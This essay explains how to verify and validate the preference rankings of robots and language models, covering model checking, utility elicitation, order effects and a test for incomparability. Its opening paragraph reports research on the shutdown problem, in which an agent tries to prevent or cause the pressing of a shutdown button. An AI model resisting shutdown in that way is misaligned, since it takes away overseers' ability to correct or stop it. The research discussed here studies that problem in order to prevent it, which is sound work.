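Thornley wants to give artificial agents gaps in their preferences on purpose, so that they shut down when someone presses a button and don't try to prevent or cause the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length.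 Such an agent would have a gap between being shut down early and being shut down late, so it would have no reason to give anything up to change the time. In early experiments, he and his collaborators reduced an agent's reward for repeating a length it had already chosen, so that it learned to vary the length at random. Cullen and colleagues (2026) have since applied the proposal to agents trained in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and that the evidence for a catastrophic version of the problem is still too thin to show whether the loss is worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the shutdown instruction lexicographic priority over every other task, which doesn't require gaps. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents comply with a shutdown request by inserting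 one into recordings of their earlier work and letting them check that it is genuine. An agent could comply without having the gaps that Thornley wants.

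## Testing whether a system has the ranking it should

A system can fail to follow the ranking its designers gave it, or it can follow a ranking that is wrong. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is what people want. Suppose the lifeboat station's list puts people above property. A program that sends the crew to the fishing boat while people are in danger fails verification. If someone had entered the list in reverse order, the same program would pass verification but fail validation.

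Designers can read a programmed agent's ranking in its code. Nobody writes down a ranking for a language model, so testers first have to infer one from its answers.

### Checking every case in a program

Ordinary testing tries some of the situations a program may face, while model checking checks whether a logical property holds in every possible run of a finite model of the system. Dennis and Fisher describe its use on the robot that follows Asimov's laws, which put people's safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third.

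The researchers isolated the part of the program that chooses a task and tested it on every combination of comparisons between two or three tasks. If the three possible results of a comparison vary freely for each law and each pair of tasks, there are 3³ = 27 combinations for two tasks and 3⁹ = 19,683 for three. The check proved, for example, that the robot chose a task violating the third law only if every other available task violated the first or second.

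This proof covers only the choice between tasks. A separate simulator supplies the comparisons, and if it wrongly predicts that a path will keep someone safe, the program will choose that path. Dennis and Fisher also point out that they did not validate the ranking. They used Asimov's laws as a test case despite the laws' well-known flaws.

Even a correct choice among the available actions may not prevent harm. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked a robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk into it. The robot's program selects the actions that are least bad for people, then narrows those to the ones least bad for the robot. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because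 the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

They had not expected the proof to succeed for both people, since the robot can't save two at once. It succeeded because the robot always moved to the same corner first, which put the hole between it and the second person whenever both were in danger. This left no safe path to the second person, so the property did not require the robot to save that person. A different rule for choosing the first move could have made the proof fail, even with the same ranking.

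Dennis and Fisher checked the landing policy, which puts people above animals, the aircraft and property, in a different way. They decided what the aircraft should do in particular situations, then checked that the policy produced that behavior for every combination of the four landing sites (15 with at least one site).

| Available sites | Combinations | Where the policy sends the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
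| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | the empty field |
| No empty field, but the road or the field with power lines | 6 | the road or the field with power lines |
| Only the field with people | 1 | the field with people |

This check is closer to validation, because the researchers compared the policy with their own judgement of each case. But it covers only these four sites. None of them threatens animals, for instance, so the check would give the same results if the policy ranked animals above people.

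### An approved rule that blocks an evacuation

Dennis and Fisher's smart home is a counterexample to some designers' argument that explicit rules make such checks unnecessary because the people affected can read and approve them. Its designers chose the principle of double effect and intended the house to evacuate people in a fire. As before, the lights count −1 and people's safety counts +10. The house has four options at night.

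| Action | Result | Sum | Why the principle forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | people stay in danger | 0 | the sum is not positive |
| Turn on the lights | people can see but stay in danger | −1 | the sum is not positive |
| Attempt an evacuation in the dark | people can't see to leave | 0 | the sum is not positive |
| Do both | people get out | 9 | the lights are a bad means to a good end |

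The principle therefore permits nothing at all. By day people can see without the lights, so a test in daylight would miss the conflict.

The team missed this because it hadn't fully understood the principle's conditions, though each line of the model looks like common sense. The simplified version in the paper appears to break two more conditions. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, but intended consequences must not be bad. It also gives no positive value to people leaving the house, although at least one intended consequence must be good.

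The designers couldn't agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to the use of electricity, which is a further result of the lights being on. The −1 would then belong to a side effect rather than to a means of escape. The sum is still 9, so the verdict on the means depends on where in the causal chain the designer records the −1, which few people asked to approve the rules would notice.

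A better safeguard is to state the required behaviour separately from the rules. The team tried to prove that the house always evacuates in a fire, regardless of the time of day or other background facts. For systems that learn their users' values, Dennis and Fisher suggest rerunning standard scenarios as the values change and reporting any wrong results.

### Inferring a language model's ranking

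Saying that a language model "prefers" one scenario to another means only that its answers look as if they came from such a preference. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected such answers from 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose the pairs that seemed most informative.

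The study used four kinds of measure:

- Decisiveness is how far the answers to a pair are from an even split, on average.
- The cycle rate is the share of sampled triples in which the preferences form a cycle.
- Stability is how well the rankings agree when the wording or format of the question changes.
- Fit is how often a utility function, estimated from some pairs, predicts the preferred option in others.

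Larger models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of completeness. But a model with a complete ranking would score low on decisiveness if the ranking contained many ties, and a model with gaps in its ranking could score high because it has to choose an option anyway.

The cycle rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Random preferences would give 25%, since two of the eight ways to answer the three pairwise comparisons among three outcomes form a cycle. Even so, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

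To measure fit, the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

If x's average utility is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, x is chosen 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, that falls to 69%. Unlike the model for driverless cars, this one allows answers about some outcomes to be noisier than answers about others. It fitted larger language models better. The largest language models also named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

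To test stability, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across seven languages, altered spelling and punctuation, different phrasings and option labels, and prompts full of unrelated software code. The correlations were high. But with outcomes this varied, the correlation can stay high even if closely ranked outcomes, which moral dilemmas often involve, switch order, because outcomes as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid disaster keep their order in any wording.

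None of these measures shows that a ranking is the right one. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. That ranking is consistent, but few people would want it. The model was also asked which state of the world it would prefer, not which is morally better, so the resulting ranking need not be an ethical preference relation.

### Newer models and the four axioms

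In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate utilities for outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%.

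They then tested whether these rankings affect the quality of a model's work. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each would fund. Excluding ties, texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the model was urged to make an effort, its texts won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognise better work.

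A good fit on two-option questions is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The models may still follow their rankings when they choose, since an agent can always pick the best available scenario without working harder for the scenarios it ranks highest.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly, with "Indifferent" as a third possible answer.

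| Axiom | Test | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the same two options in both orders | a different choice in each order, or a refusal to compare |
| Transitivity | all three pairs from a triple | a cycle |
| Continuity | a sure $20 against a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | switching between them more than once |
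| Independence | two lotteries, before and after mixing each with the same third one | a reversed preference |

In several model families, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. In the tests of continuity and independence, models were instructed to maximise their monetary gain, so these tests measure how consistently a model pursues a given goal, not whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

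In two of the paper's sample transcripts, Qwen3-8B also answered "Indifferent" without appearing to judge the options equally good. When prompted to act angry, it gave this answer to a choice between $20 and $30, reasoning that anger would make it stop caring about the choices. Without such an instruction, it gave the same answer to a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, after failing to settle on an interest rate.

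A prompt can also reverse a model's answer to an easy moral comparison. One option was certain to save one life, and the other at least three. When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B chose the first as morally better, even though it had calculated that the second saved more lives on average.

### When the answer is always "A"

Accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer may make a model appear to have a ranking when it has none. In a case study in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that high-level results from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate once a model could say it was indifferent. They also asked five models 180 survey questions about cultural values. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Because the questions were about cultural values,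 the results show how strongly format can matter but not how stable a ranking of outcomes is.

Mazeika and colleagues had themselves examined one effect of format, which is that models sometimes choose the same letter whichever option it stands for. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers concluded that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that the utilities predicted other choices better after averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split. *Sparks of Rationality* would count the same answers as a violation of completeness.

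The car example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the amount of money, but not that $3,000 and the car are tied. If they were equal, $3,100 would be better than the car. If there was a gap between them, $3,100 might not be better than the car, even if $10,000 was. The published example has no amounts between $3,000 and $10,000.

Later evidence on these letter effects is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that they are concentrated where two options have similar utilities, as expected if they express indifference. But Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that the effects also depend on how the tester accesses the model. They put 18 dilemmas to nine models 40 times each, half in each order, and counted the dilemmas in which the same letter won in both orders.

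| Model and access | Same letter in both orders | How one-sided the choices were, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access with reasoning | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, restricted client | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 22% | 0.63 |

Tossing a coin for every answer would give the same winning letter in about 34% of dilemmas, so only figures well above that indicate that a model is choosing a fixed letter. Through the restricted client, DeepSeek looked almost perfectly neutral, but with reasoning it made clear choices. Reasoning may have created those preferences instead of revealing them, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the figures with reasoning are the model's true values. But their result shows that a model can produce an even split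 without responding to the content at all. Testers should therefore report the results for each order separately.

Some newer models still choose differently when the order of the options changes. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the options changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive pairs for Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B, but hardly affected the choices of GPT-5.6-Terra or Gemma4-31B.

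### One order or several

Averaging can also turn several consistent orders into one inconsistent set of answers, as majority voting can with people's rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one task, the models chose which of two characters a car should sacrifice, from a set of 50 Moral Machine characters.

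Suppose a model has a single ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every comparison. If it chooses x over y and y over z each at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice the male athlete before the male executive and the executive before the old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

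Mazeika and colleagues' utility model can break the same rule, because it allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 16, 0.1 and 0.1. Then x is preferred to y 60% of the time and y to z 99% of the time, but x is preferred to z only 69% of the time. So a violation of the rule doesn't by itself refute their model. A cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's is stronger evidence against it, because in their model the outcome with the higher average utility is always preferred more than half the time.

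Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model in effect draws one of several orders each time it answers. On the Moral Machine task, their estimates of the effective number of orders ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and the estimate for human answers was 2.6. A user who asks once gets an answer from one of these orders, and that answer may differ from the average a tester reports.

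A system's answers can also be inconsistent when it is asked for amounts rather than rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers.

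### A test for ties and gaps

A tester can combine the small-improvement test with repeated questions and the option to answer "cannot rank". For scenarios X and Y, let X⁺ and Y⁺ be the same scenarios with a small, definite benefit added.

1. Ask which is morally better in each of the pairs X and Y, X⁺ and Y, and X and Y⁺. Allow four answers: the first, the second, equally good, or cannot rank.
2. Add control questions. Compare X⁺ with X and Y⁺ with Y, and include a pair with an obvious answer.
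3. Repeat every question in both orders and in several wordings, and keep separate counts for each order.
4. Ask the main questions again with only two permitted answers, to see what a forced choice would have hidden.

The controls matter because some models answer "cannot rank" too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models received lists of preferences and had to infer what followed from them. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often labeled two items incomparable even though a chain of preferences connected them. Other models' answers relied on an order that the lists didn't support, usually without stating that assumption.

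Suppose the lifeboat station tests a language model on two pairs of rescues. East and West involve similar yachts with the same number of people in the same danger. Sailor and Rocks are the two rescues that the committee at first couldn't rank. In each improved version, the crew also recovers the luggage. Each row of this table has 40 answers, five for each combination of four wordings and two orders. The counts in this table and the next are invented.

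| Question | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Cannot rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East or West | 2 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| East⁺ or West | 37 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| East or West⁺ | 1 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Sailor or Rocks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Sailor⁺ or Rocks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Sailor or Rocks⁺ | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Control: Sailor⁺ or Sailor | 39 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control: Rocks⁺ or Rocks | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
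| Control: Sailor or staying in harbour | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

East and West tie, because adding the luggage to either one makes the model prefer it. Adding the luggage to Sailor or Rocks produces no preference, so those two don't tie. The controls show that the model counts the luggage as an improvement and can rank an easy pair, so the comparison between Sailor and Rocks is missing. These answers don't show whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or a real gap.

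The forced version has 20 answers in each order.

| Question | Chose the first-named rescue when it was option A | Chose it when it was option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East or West | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| East⁺ or West | 20 | 19 | 98% |
| Sailor or Rocks | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Sailor⁺ or Rocks | 20 | 1 | 53% |

The improved versions let the tester tell the two pairs apart even though the model had no option to answer "cannot rank". Without them, averaging would make both pairs look like ties.

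If the improvement is too small, the model may ignore it even in the control questions, and if it is too large, it can lead the model to rank options it did not rank before, as $10,000 may have done with the car. The tester can start with a small benefit and increase it in steps. A tie breaks at the first step large enough to change the answers to the control questions, while a gap lasts for several steps.

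The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a clear result, such as 18 of 20 answers in each order. Coin tosses would reach 18 in a given order about once in 5,000 attempts. But with 40 answers in total, an even split has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the tester could miss a slight leaning. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 answers.

The specification determines whether the 31 "cannot rank" answers are a fault. If the station gave the model its repaired order, which puts Sailor above Rocks, the answers fail verification. If it gave no order, the answers match the committee's own first judgement, and the committee has to decide whether it wants a system that leaves this pair unranked. In either case, the station should run the two calls in a simulator with one boat available and record where the system sends the crew.
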